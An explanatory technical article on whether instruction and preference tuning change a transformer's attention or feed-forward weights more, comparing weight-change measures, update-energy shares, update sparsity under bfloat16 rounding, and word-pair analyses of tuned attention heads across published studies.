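# Attention and feed-forward weights in instruction tuning and preference tuning: which of them carries the change

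## The attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer, and what post-training does to them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention module and a feed-forward module. The attention module moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward module, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they train it further on example answers, judgements of which answer is better, and problems with checkable solutions. The resulting tuned model, often released as "instruct" or "chat", answers questions and follows instructions.

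Post-training normally leaves a model's architecture alone, so a tuned model differs from its base model only in the values of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 this way to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of a model's weights belong to attention or feed-forward modules. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, argued that tuning shifts attention towards the verbs in instructions and feed-forward layers towards the tasks users ask for.

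### One token through one layer

When a transformer processes the prompt "Madrid is located in", it looks up a vector for the last token, "in". In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. It is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

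A layer makes two additions. If $z$ is the stream on entry, then

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(z')).$$

Norm rescales the vector before a module uses it. The attention update can bring information from "Madrid" and "located" to the position of "in". The feed-forward update then works on the result without access to any other position. After the last layer, the model scores the stream against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

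An attention module consists of heads that run in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Write $x_t$ for the rescaled stream at position $t$. Each head computes a query, a key and a value,

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s,$$

and from these an attention pattern and an output:

$$A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, v_s.$$

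Here $s$ runs over position $t$ and the positions before it, $d_h$ is the width of the head (128 in this model), and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so the distance between positions affects the score. The module's update is the sum of its heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two separable halves. The query and key matrices determine which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form. Training could change either half without changing the other.

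The feed-forward module in most current open models has the gated form that Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* under the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\phi$ is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and takes large negative ones nearly to zero. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this design. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector inside the brackets. Neuron $j$ has a row $g_j$ of the gate matrix, a row $u_j$ of the up matrix and a column $d_j$ of the down matrix. Its activation is $a_j = \phi(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x)$, and it adds $a_j d_j$ to the stream. An attention head also adds one vector to the stream,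 so heads and neurons can be compared on one scale.

### How many weights each module has

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of the 8B model. The residual stream is 4,096 wide, the feed-forward layers are 14,336 wide, and the 8 key-value heads are each 128 wide, for a total of 1,024.

| Matrix | Size | Weights per layer (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
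| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| **Attention, total** | | **41.9 (19%)** |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 |
| **Feed-forward, total** | | **176.2 (81%)** |

Older transformers divided their weights more evenly between attention and feed-forward modules. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives $4d^2$ weights per layer for attention and $8d^2$ for feed-forward, or one third and two thirds, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures are $2.5d^2$ and $10.5d^2$. Attention has fewer weights relative to $d^2$ because four query heads now share each key and value head, and feed-forward has more because gating adds a third matrix.

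The number of weights in each module affects how to interpret any measurement of where post-training acts. If training shifted every weight in a layer by the same amount, 81% of the total squared change would fall in the feed-forward module because it holds 81% of the weights, regardless of what the module does.

### Feed-forward layers as memory, attention as routing

The comparison matters because of an older hypothesis that feed-forward layers store knowledge and attention retrieves what is relevant to the current text. The best-known version of the storage claim comes from Geva and colleagues, who wrote the older, ungated feed-forward layer as $f(xK^\top)V$ and treated each row of $K$ as a key and the matching row of $V$ as a value. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. In a gated layer, a neuron's gate and up weights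 together act as the key, and its down weights act as the value.

To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students who read the fragments found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to military passages ending in "base" or "bases". The evidence on values was weaker. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top predicted token almost never matched the token that followed the key's strongest fragment. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A layer's output combined hundreds of neurons (the proposed memories) at a time, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons taken alone.

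The standard example of attention routing information between tokens is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only models. When a token appears for a second time, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. The model can therefore complete a name that appeared earlier in the text, even if the name isn't stored in its weights.

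Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, compared the two mechanisms by training a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token preceded either a target that varied from sequence to sequence or, half the time, a fixed "noise" token. The trained model predicted noise about half the time, matching its training data. With the second feed-forward layer removed, it predicted the correct target with probability 0.98. So the feed-forward layer held the fixed association, and attention looked up the target. Pythia-1B, a real language model, showed a related effect. Given "Madrid is located in", it assigned "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After the researchers replaced feed-forward weights with a low-rank approximation, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. This doesn't quite fit the claim that feed-forward layers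 store facts, since simplifying their weights made the correct answer more likely. Chen and colleagues class the recall of such a fact as reasoning, because it combines a subject with a relation, and they attribute the tendency to write "the" after "in" to feed-forward layers.

The clearest support for the storage view comes from a weight-swapping experiment. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer models on random binary sequences, then on a new set until the models had forgotten the first. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the forgotten sequences rose above chance with no further training. The sequences had no structure to generalise from, so the recovered information must have been in the feed-forward weights.

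Attention also contributes to memory. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to memorise random pairs, with some weights frozen at their random starting values. With nothing frozen, the model reached 100% accuracy. Freezing only the query and key weights cut accuracy to 69%. Freezing the feed-forward weights cut it to 19%, but also halved the number of trainable weights. Attention's role may also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced factual recall mainly to early feed-forward layers in GPT and most Llama models, but found a large role for early attention layers in Qwen. The Qwen result depended on the method. Restoring or blocking the output of early attention layers had large effects, but a third intervention,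 severing, had little. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still says there is strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, which seems fair as a description of a general tendency.

If post-training leaves a model's knowledge about the same and mainly changes how it responds to requests, the hypothesis suggests that the important changes should be in attention.

### The training methods

Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of a prompt and a good response. It uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

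Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's rankings of a model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to the instruction-tuned model it started as.

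*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the final number in a math problem is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced it as a final stage called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) applies it to two sets of math problems and to instructions that a program can check.

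Developers combine these stages. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the usual modern sequence as supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, whereas *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a reward model in place of DPO. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a released "instruct" model therefore gives the sum of the changes from several kinds of training, and the subtraction alone cannot show which change came from which kind.

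LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts which weights can change, and it works with any of these objectives. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original matrix $W_0$ and trained an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. They added it only to attention matrices and left the feed-forward modules frozen for simplicity and to save parameters, so their choice is not evidence about where the change belongs.

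### Three meanings of "carrier"

Saying that a module carries the effect of post-training can mean that its weights changed most, that training it alone would produce the effect, or that the tuned behaviour depends on it. Each claim needs a different kind of experiment, and the three can be true of different modules.

Suppose a user writes "Answer in French", followed by a question. In the base model, one neuron in a late layer already promotes French words when a "French" signal reaches the position where the answer begins. The neuron's push towards French is 4 times the signal, and the model answers in French if the push exceeds 2. One attention head supplies the signal, which equals the head's attention to the word "French". In the base model that attention is only 0.1, so the push is 0.4. Instruction tuning changes the head's query weights, which raises the attention to 0.8 and the push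 to 3.2 without changing the neuron.

| Model | Attention to "French" | Neuron's gain | Push | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | English |
| Tuned | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | French |
| Tuned, neuron disabled | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | English |
| Tuned, head's weights set back to base | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | English |
| Base, then only feed-forward weights trained | 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 | French |

Suppose the same tuning also nudged millions of other feed-forward weights to match the tone of the example answers. Judging by how far the weights moved, we would then credit the feed-forward modules, although none of that movement produced the French. Training only the feed-forward weights would also produce the French, because a larger gain can make up for a weak signal, but ordinary tuning did not produce it that way. Disabling the neuron stops the French even though the neuron's weights never changed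 and the change in the attention head was enough to produce it.

Something similar happens in real networks. When Dong and colleagues froze query and key weights at random values and trained everything else from scratch, induction heads still formed, and accuracy on a retrieval task reached 97%, against 100% for the full model. A variant with random attention patterns that ignored the input reached 11%. The task required attention that responds to the text, but not trained query and key weights, because training could instead shape the activations those weights receive.

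Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their method on this distinction in *Weight Patching*. Activation patching, the more common technique, copies a component's output from one run into another. They warn that this can make a component look important when it only passes on or amplifies a signal from earlier layers. Weight patching instead copies the component's weights from the tuned model into the base model and leaves the input unchanged. In the invented example, copying either the neuron's output or the head's weights into the base model would produce French, but copying the neuron's weights would do nothing.

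## How far the weights of each module move

Many developers publish a model's weights from before and after post-training, so anyone can subtract one set from the other. The difference has billions of entries, so researchers have to reduce it to a few numbers to compare attention with feed-forward modules. Two reasonable ways of reducing the same update can lead to different conclusions about which modules moved more.

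### Four measures of change

Let $W_0$ be a base matrix with $n$ entries, $W_1$ the same matrix after tuning, and $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$ the update. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Relative weight change compares the size of the update with the size of the original matrix. Root-mean-square (RMS) change is the typical distance that one entry moved:

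$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F}, \qquad \text{RMS change} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The share of update energy is a module's part of all the squared change in the model. For a module $m$ that contains several matrices,

$$E_m = \frac{\sum_{W \in m} \|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sum_{\text{all } W} \|\Delta W\|_F^2}.$$

The fourth measure counts entries instead of adding them up. It is the share of weights that moved by more than a threshold $\tau$:

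$$C_\tau = \frac{\text{number of entries with } |\Delta W_{ij}| > \tau}{n}.$$

Some researchers use a fixed amount for $\tau$, and others use a percentage of each weight's original value.

Suppose post-training moves every weight in a Llama-3.1-8B layer by exactly 0.001, up or down. The feed-forward weights then account for 81% of the total squared change, which matches their share of the layer's weights. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the typical size of a weight before tuning was 0.01 in attention and 0.02 in feed-forward.

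| Measure | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 10% | 5% |
| RMS change | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of update energy | 19% | 81% |
| Share changed by more than 0.0005 | 100% | 100% |

Attention leads on the first measure, feed-forward leads on the third, and they tie on the other two. Dividing a module's energy share by its share of the weights corrects for size. A result of 1 means the module's weights moved as far as the average weight in the model. The square root of the ratio of two modules' results is the ratio of their RMS changes.

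### How close tuned models stay to their base models

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, a study presented at ICML 2026, compared post-trained variants in eight configurations from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Post-training altered all 291 to 339 tensors in each model (a tensor is one stored array of weights, such as a query matrix), but the changes were small. Blocks of weights kept a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 and a relative Frobenius distance below 0.13.

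Those two figures are nearly equivalent. Cosine similarity treats two sets of weights as long vectors and measures the angle between them, with 1 meaning the same direction. If a matrix keeps its overall size, a relative change of $r$ gives a cosine of $1 - r^2/2$, so weights can change by 13% and still have a similarity of 0.992. Qwen2.5-Coder, which the study classes as an independently trained variant, had a similarity of only about 0.64.

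The researchers also built a loader that saves memory by letting variants share weights. Five of the eight configurations kept at least 94% of their original quality. The other three lost more than 6%, so weights that are similar by these measures are not always interchangeable.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the gap between base and instruct models with absolute differences instead of squares:

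$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_B - W_I|}{\sum |W_B| + \sum |W_I|}.$$

Here $W_B$ and $W_I$ are the base and instruct weights. The denominator includes the weights of both models, so $\sigma$ is about half the average change relative to the average weight. Llama-3.1-8B has a $\sigma$ of 0.018, so its weights moved by about 3.6% of their average size. Across nine base-instruct pairs, $\sigma$ ranged from 0.003 for Yi-6B to 0.042 for Qwen3-0.6B.

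The paper concludes that larger models have smaller gaps. The four Qwen 3 models roughly fit this, with gaps of 0.042, 0.033, 0.027 and 0.027 at 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. But Yi-6B's gap is a third of the larger Yi-Coder-9B's, so the training recipe probably matters at least as much as size.

Wu and colleagues made use of the closeness between the base and instruct models' weights. They trained the base model on 2,000 examples and added the resulting weight update to the instruct model. For Qwen3-4B, the update still worked after the transfer, giving an average benchmark score of 69.4, compared with 68.0 for the instruct model with no further training and 65.7 after training it directly.

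These averages pool attention and feed-forward weights. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares layers, not modules. It found the largest weight changes in the top layers of OLMo 2 and Mistral models that had gone through supervised tuning only. Its measure adds up the four attention matrices of each layer and leaves out the feed-forward ones.

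### Shares of update energy

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) breaks down a weight update by matrix for Qwen3-14B, trained to play chess with LoRA adapters on all seven matrices of each layer. The model reasoned by feeding its hidden vectors back in as input instead of writing words. Kshirsagar then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward that required legal moves, and the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. The difference between the adapters before and after those steps is due only to reinforcement learning.

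| Matrix | Share of update energy |
|---|---|
| Gate | 56.5% |
| Up | 18.7% |
| Down | 10.9% |
| **Feed-forward, total** | **86.2%** |
| Query | 7.6% |
| Output | 4.1% |
| Key | 1.3% |
| Value | 0.9% |
| **Attention, total** | **13.8%** |

Qwen3-14B has about four feed-forward weights for every attention weight, much like Llama-3.1-8B, so a change spread evenly across the weights would have put about 81% of the energy in feed-forward modules, not far below the actual 86.2%. The gate matrix has three times the energy of the up matrix and five times that of the down matrix, and size cannot explain this because all three matrices are the same size. Per weight, the gate moved about 1.7 times as far as the up matrix and 2.3 times as far as the down matrix.

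This was one training run on one narrow task. Full training could also divide the energy differently, because the number of trainable weights in a LoRA adapter grows with the height plus the width of a matrix, while the number of weights in the matrix itself grows with the height times the width.

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) applied several of these measures to two medical models and the general chat models they came from. The chat models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the updates contain only the later specialist training. In the step from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, feed-forward matrices account for 87.8% of the update energy, but they also make up 87.4% of the weights. A typical attention weight therefore moved only about 2% less than a typical feed-forward weight.

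The second pair, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and MedGemma-4B-IT, looks different. Feed-forward matrices again hold most of the energy, 65.0%, but attention has 35.0% of the energy with only 16.7% of the weights. Per weight, attention moved about 1.6 times as far. The relative changes in the text-processing part of the model were:

| Matrix | Relative weight change |
|---|---|
| Key | 0.373 |
| Down | 0.370 |
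| Query | 0.368 |
| Value | 0.338 |
| Output | 0.337 |
| Gate | 0.261 |
| Up | 0.243 |

These changes are far larger than the 0.13 limit in the block-level study. Eight of the ten matrices with the largest relative change belonged to attention, led by the key matrix of layer 27 at 0.854.

Relative to their original size, the down matrices changed about as much as the key and query matrices, but they account for only about 9% of the energy with 28% of the weights. Their relative change is high because their original weights were small. For example, the down matrix in layer 11 changed by 0.830 relative to its original size, almost as much as the key matrix in layer 27, but a typical entry in the key matrix moved about four times as far (0.0173 versus 0.0044).

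In MedGemma, the feed-forward weights change more than the attention weights when measured by energy, but less when measured by distance per weight. By relative change, which module changes more depends on which feed-forward matrix is compared.

### What each part of the medical update contributes

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* also tested whether the size of a change predicts its effect. It added only part of the medical update to the general model and measured accuracy on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. MedGemma's full gain over Gemma was 8.5 percentage points, and HuatuoGPT's over Qwen was 4.5. The table gives the fraction of the full gain that each partial update produced. Values above 1 mean that the partly updated model scored higher than the released medical model.

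| Part of the update added | MedGemma | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Attention only | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Random matrices with as many weights as feed-forward | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| Random matrices with as much energy as feed-forward | 0.56 | 1.10 |

The feed-forward part did better than the attention part in both models. It was also larger, so the researchers tested whether size was the reason, with results in the last two rows. For each row, they drew ten random sets of matrices from the whole update and averaged the results. Random sets with the same number of weights did slightly better than the feed-forward matrices. Compared with random sets of equal energy, the feed-forward matrices did better in MedGemma and slightly worse in HuatuoGPT. The study concludes that neither module uniquely explains the medical gain.

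The random sets are a weaker check than they appear. Attention holds only 16.7% of the weights in MedGemma, so a random set with 83.3% of the weights must be at least four fifths feed-forward. The comparison therefore shows that swapping some feed-forward matrices for attention matrices does no harm, but not that the feed-forward changes were unimportant.

In HuatuoGPT, attention had about 12% of the energy but produced 34% of the gain on its own. In MedGemma, its shares of energy and gain were about equal.

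The researchers also tested types of matrix individually in HuatuoGPT. The down matrices produced 0.51 of the gain, the up matrices 0.44 and the gate matrices 0.37. Their energy shares are in the opposite order but differ by only a few points. Among the attention matrices, the output matrices produced 0.18, the value matrices 0.06, and the query and key matrices almost nothing.

The HuatuoGPT figures are rough. Removing the attention part from the full update leaves exactly the feed-forward part, so the study's removal and addition tests should give the same result. For MedGemma, both gave 0.699, but for HuatuoGPT, adding the feed-forward part gave 1.024 and removing the attention part gave 0.756. Feed-forward is still well ahead of attention by either HuatuoGPT figure.

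### Sparse updates and number precision

Counts of changed weights seemed to show that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training with seven methods, including DPO and several forms of reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights did not change. For the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model, 81.4% were the same after DPO. Supervised tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

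They then repeated DPO training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight in the new model was within 0.0001 of its value in the first, and the average score was slightly higher (41.9 against 40.3). They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

In the two cases broken down by matrix, DPO and the reinforcement learning method PRIME, nearly all attention and feed-forward matrices had similar shares of unchanged weights. Only the normalisation layers stood out, with almost no change.

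Part of this sparsity comes from how the weights are stored. Most open models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. The next bfloat16 number above 1.0 is about 1.0078, so an increase from 1.0 to 1.002 rounds back to 1.0. The gaps are smaller for smaller numbers. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts exactly at one of these values has to move by about 0.00006 before the stored value changes.

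Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, worked out how bfloat16 rounding affects training. As a rule of thumb, bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than 1/256 of the weight. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and the usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly that much per step. A weight of 0.02 would therefore need about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

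In experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The training program keeps a more precise float32 copy of the weights, where the small changes accumulate.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared storage formats directly. They trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning and counted the weights that changed in an average step:

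| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from rounding. In each step, between 94% and 95% of tensors contained at least one changed bfloat16 value, so the unchanged weights were spread across nearly all the tensors.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This threshold can miss real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002, because neighbouring bfloat16 values in that range are less than 0.00001 apart. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a relative threshold of 0.1% instead, which catches every change that bfloat16 can store. Reinforcement learning still left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in the models examined, compared with 0.6% to 18.8%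 for supervised tuning.

The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised tuning is therefore real in the stored weights, but its meaning is less clear. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in float32, with no improvement in performance. Reinforcement learning usually runs at lower learning rates than supervised tuning, which could account for much of the gap.

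Rounding also casts doubt on the experiment with frozen weights, because freezing weights should hardly matter if their changes would have been too small to register anyway. Rounding may also explain why the normalisation layers appear to change so little, since their weights are often much larger than those in the matrices and need a larger change before it registers.

Zhu and colleagues argue that numerical precision only partly explains which weights change. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and methods. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In layer 13, this overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Rounding would cause some of this overlap, because small weights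 change visibly in any run. But the changed weights also formed stripes along rows and columns, which suggests that the base model's structure influences where changes occur.

If the five runs changed similar numbers of weights, those chance figures also imply that roughly 64% of entries changed in the value matrix, 61% to 62% in the three feed-forward matrices, 60% in the query matrix, 58% in the key matrix and 54% in the output matrix. The feed-forward percentages fall within the range of the attention percentages.

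### Changes by matrix under reinforcement learning

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) counted the changed weights in each matrix separately. They first trained base models on about 27 billion more tokens, with an emphasis on maths, code and science (a stage they call mid-training), and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of weights that reinforcement learning changed by more than 1% of their previous value.

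| Matrix | Granite-3.3 (8B) | Nemotron-H (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Key | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Value | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Output | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Gate | 5.4% | – |
| Up | 4.9% | – |
| Down | 5.0% | – |

Runwal and colleagues emphasise the value and output matrices, which determine what an attention head copies. In Granite these matrices lead only narrowly. The gate matrix is 0.2 points behind the output matrix, and the plain average is 5.1% for both the four attention matrices and the three feed-forward matrices.

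Attention's lead is clearer in Nemotron-H, where 6.5% of attention weights changed overall, compared with 5.5% of feed-forward weights. But Nemotron-H is unusual because only 4 of its 52 layers use attention, while about 24 use Mamba, a different way of carrying information along the text. In one small component of the Mamba layers, 17.4% of the weights changed, a larger share than in any attention matrix.

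The totals depend heavily on the threshold. In Granite, 17.7% of weights moved by more than 0.1%, 5.0% by more than 1%, and 0.5% by more than 10%. Matrices with many small weights also tend to score higher, because a small weight needs less movement to cross a percentage threshold. The learning rate in these runs started at 0.0000005 and fell steadily to zero over 1,000 steps. If Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, no weight could move much more than 0.00025, which is 1% of 0.025. A weight much larger than 0.025 could therefore hardly cross the 1% threshold in any module. The small differences between matrices may partly reflect the initial size of their weights.

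Mid-training moved the weights hundreds of times further than reinforcement learning did, and it changed feed-forward modules more than attention modules. In Granite, the relative change was 0.329 for feed-forward modules and 0.175 for attention. In Nemotron-H, it was 0.289 for feed-forward modules and 0.230 for attention. In MedGemma, by contrast, most attention matrices changed more in relative terms than the gate and up matrices.

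In the same study, similar amounts of weight change had different effects on performance. Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, without mid-training. In Granite, this changed 7.5% of value weights, 6.7% of output weights and 6.1% of gate weights, close to the pattern in the table. But scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed near zero for most of the base models, while the mid-trained models improved.

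The second comparison varied the mid-training data. One mixture contained maths and code, and the other added science. The two mixtures moved Granite's weights by almost the same distance, 0.177 and 0.175, but in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.52 between the updates. After reinforcement learning, the model with science data scored 52.9 on a test of expert-level science questions, and the model without it scored 35.5.

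## Attention heads and instruction words

The size of an update doesn't show how tuning changes what an attention head does. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu et al., released in 2023 and published at NAACL in June 2024) gives the best-known account, which is that tuned heads respond more to instruction words such as "write" and "classify". Later studies measured attention directly or tested individual heads, and they support the narrower claim that some heads in tuned models attend more to instructions while average attention changes little.

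### Reading word pairs from the weights

Wu and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained from it, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their analysis of attention heads uses no prompts, only the models' weights. It starts from the score that a head would give to a pair of words $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{score}(a,b) \propto \sum_{d} \left(e_a \cdot w_Q^{d}\right)\left(e_b \cdot w_K^{d}\right).$$

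Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the words' embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first layer. The vectors $w_Q^d$ and $w_K^d$ are the weights that produce entry $d$ of the query and of the key. The paper calls each of these weight vectors a neuron, though they have nothing to do with the neurons of a feed-forward module. The score is high when the two words strongly activate matching query and key neurons. The analysis then has five steps:

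1. For each query neuron, find the 100 words that activate it most, and do the same for the matching key neuron.
2. Pair every query word with every key word, which gives 10,000 candidates.
3. Keep only the pairs whose words have similar GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older set of word vectors built from counts of which words occur near each other.
4. Pool the remaining pairs from all of a head's neurons and take the 100 most frequent as a description of the head.
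5. Compare the head's list before and after tuning.

The researchers included the third step because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated groups of words, so without it most of the 10,000 pairs would be coincidental. They set each word's cut-off at its average similarity to 1,000 frequent words plus 1.96 standard deviations. A pair's similarity had to exceed the higher of its two words' cut-offs.

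The lists changed more in deeper layers. In the first eight heads of the last layer, between 62% and 72% of the pairs remained after tuning. The pairs are hard to interpret. One head links "exponent" with "multiplication", which makes sense, but it also links "jersey" with "zealand", and another head links "ohio" with "supreme". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs from one head don't form a clear concept.

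### Instruction verbs against ordinary verbs

To connect these changes to instructions, they chose 45 instruction verbs and a control set of 3,000 frequent verbs. For each verb, among the heads where the number of pairs containing that verb changed, they calculated the share where it rose. 50% means that as many heads gained pairs as lost them. The table shows the average over verbs.

| Models | Layers | Instruction verbs | Frequent verbs | p-value |
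|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Vicuna | 1–8 | 65.96% | 49.61% | 0.005 |
| | 9–16 | 62.30% | 50.72% | 0.133 |
| | 17–24 | 52.15% | 50.87% | 0.879 |
| | 25–32 | 43.49% | 48.71% | 0.486 |
| Mistral to Mistral-Instruct | 1–8 | 68.92% | 52.72% | 0.011 |
| | 9–16 | 55.62% | 51.84% | 0.670 |
| | 17–24 | 66.92% | 52.95% | 0.064 |
| | 25–32 | 57.04% | 52.13% | 0.570 |

Only the first eight layers show a significant difference at the 0.05 level. The paper describes the shift as covering the bottom and middle layers, but the difference in the middle layers isn't significant in either family.

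Running eight tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by eight, to about 0.006, and only the LLaMA result is below that. The agreement between the two model families is better evidence than either p-value, because the clearest difference is in the same layers in both.

Even there, the effect has many exceptions. The standard deviation across instruction verbs is 27 percentage points for LLaMA and 30 for Mistral. The measure also counts a head that gains one pair the same as a head that gains ten.

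### What the word-pair method leaves out

Only heads in the first layer receive something close to raw word embeddings. Each head's input is the rescaled residual stream, which by layer 20 also contains the output of 19 attention modules and 19 feed-forward modules. The method is therefore most accurate in the early layers, where it also finds its only significant results. Tuning may have affected those layers most, or it may have affected later layers in ways that can't be detected using word embeddings.

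The score also ignores position. The rotation that LLaMA and Mistral apply to queries and keys works on two entries at a time. For two tokens $\delta$ positions apart, one such pair of entries contributes

$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos(\delta\theta) + (q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)\sin(\delta\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token. Wu and colleagues' formula keeps only $q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$, which is the score at distance zero, when a token attends to itself. In the fastest-rotating pair, $\theta$ is one radian. At a distance of three tokens the cosine is −0.99, so two words that the formula treats as a strong match would push the score down. The slowest-rotating pairs hardly turn over the length of a normal prompt, and for them the formula is a good approximation.

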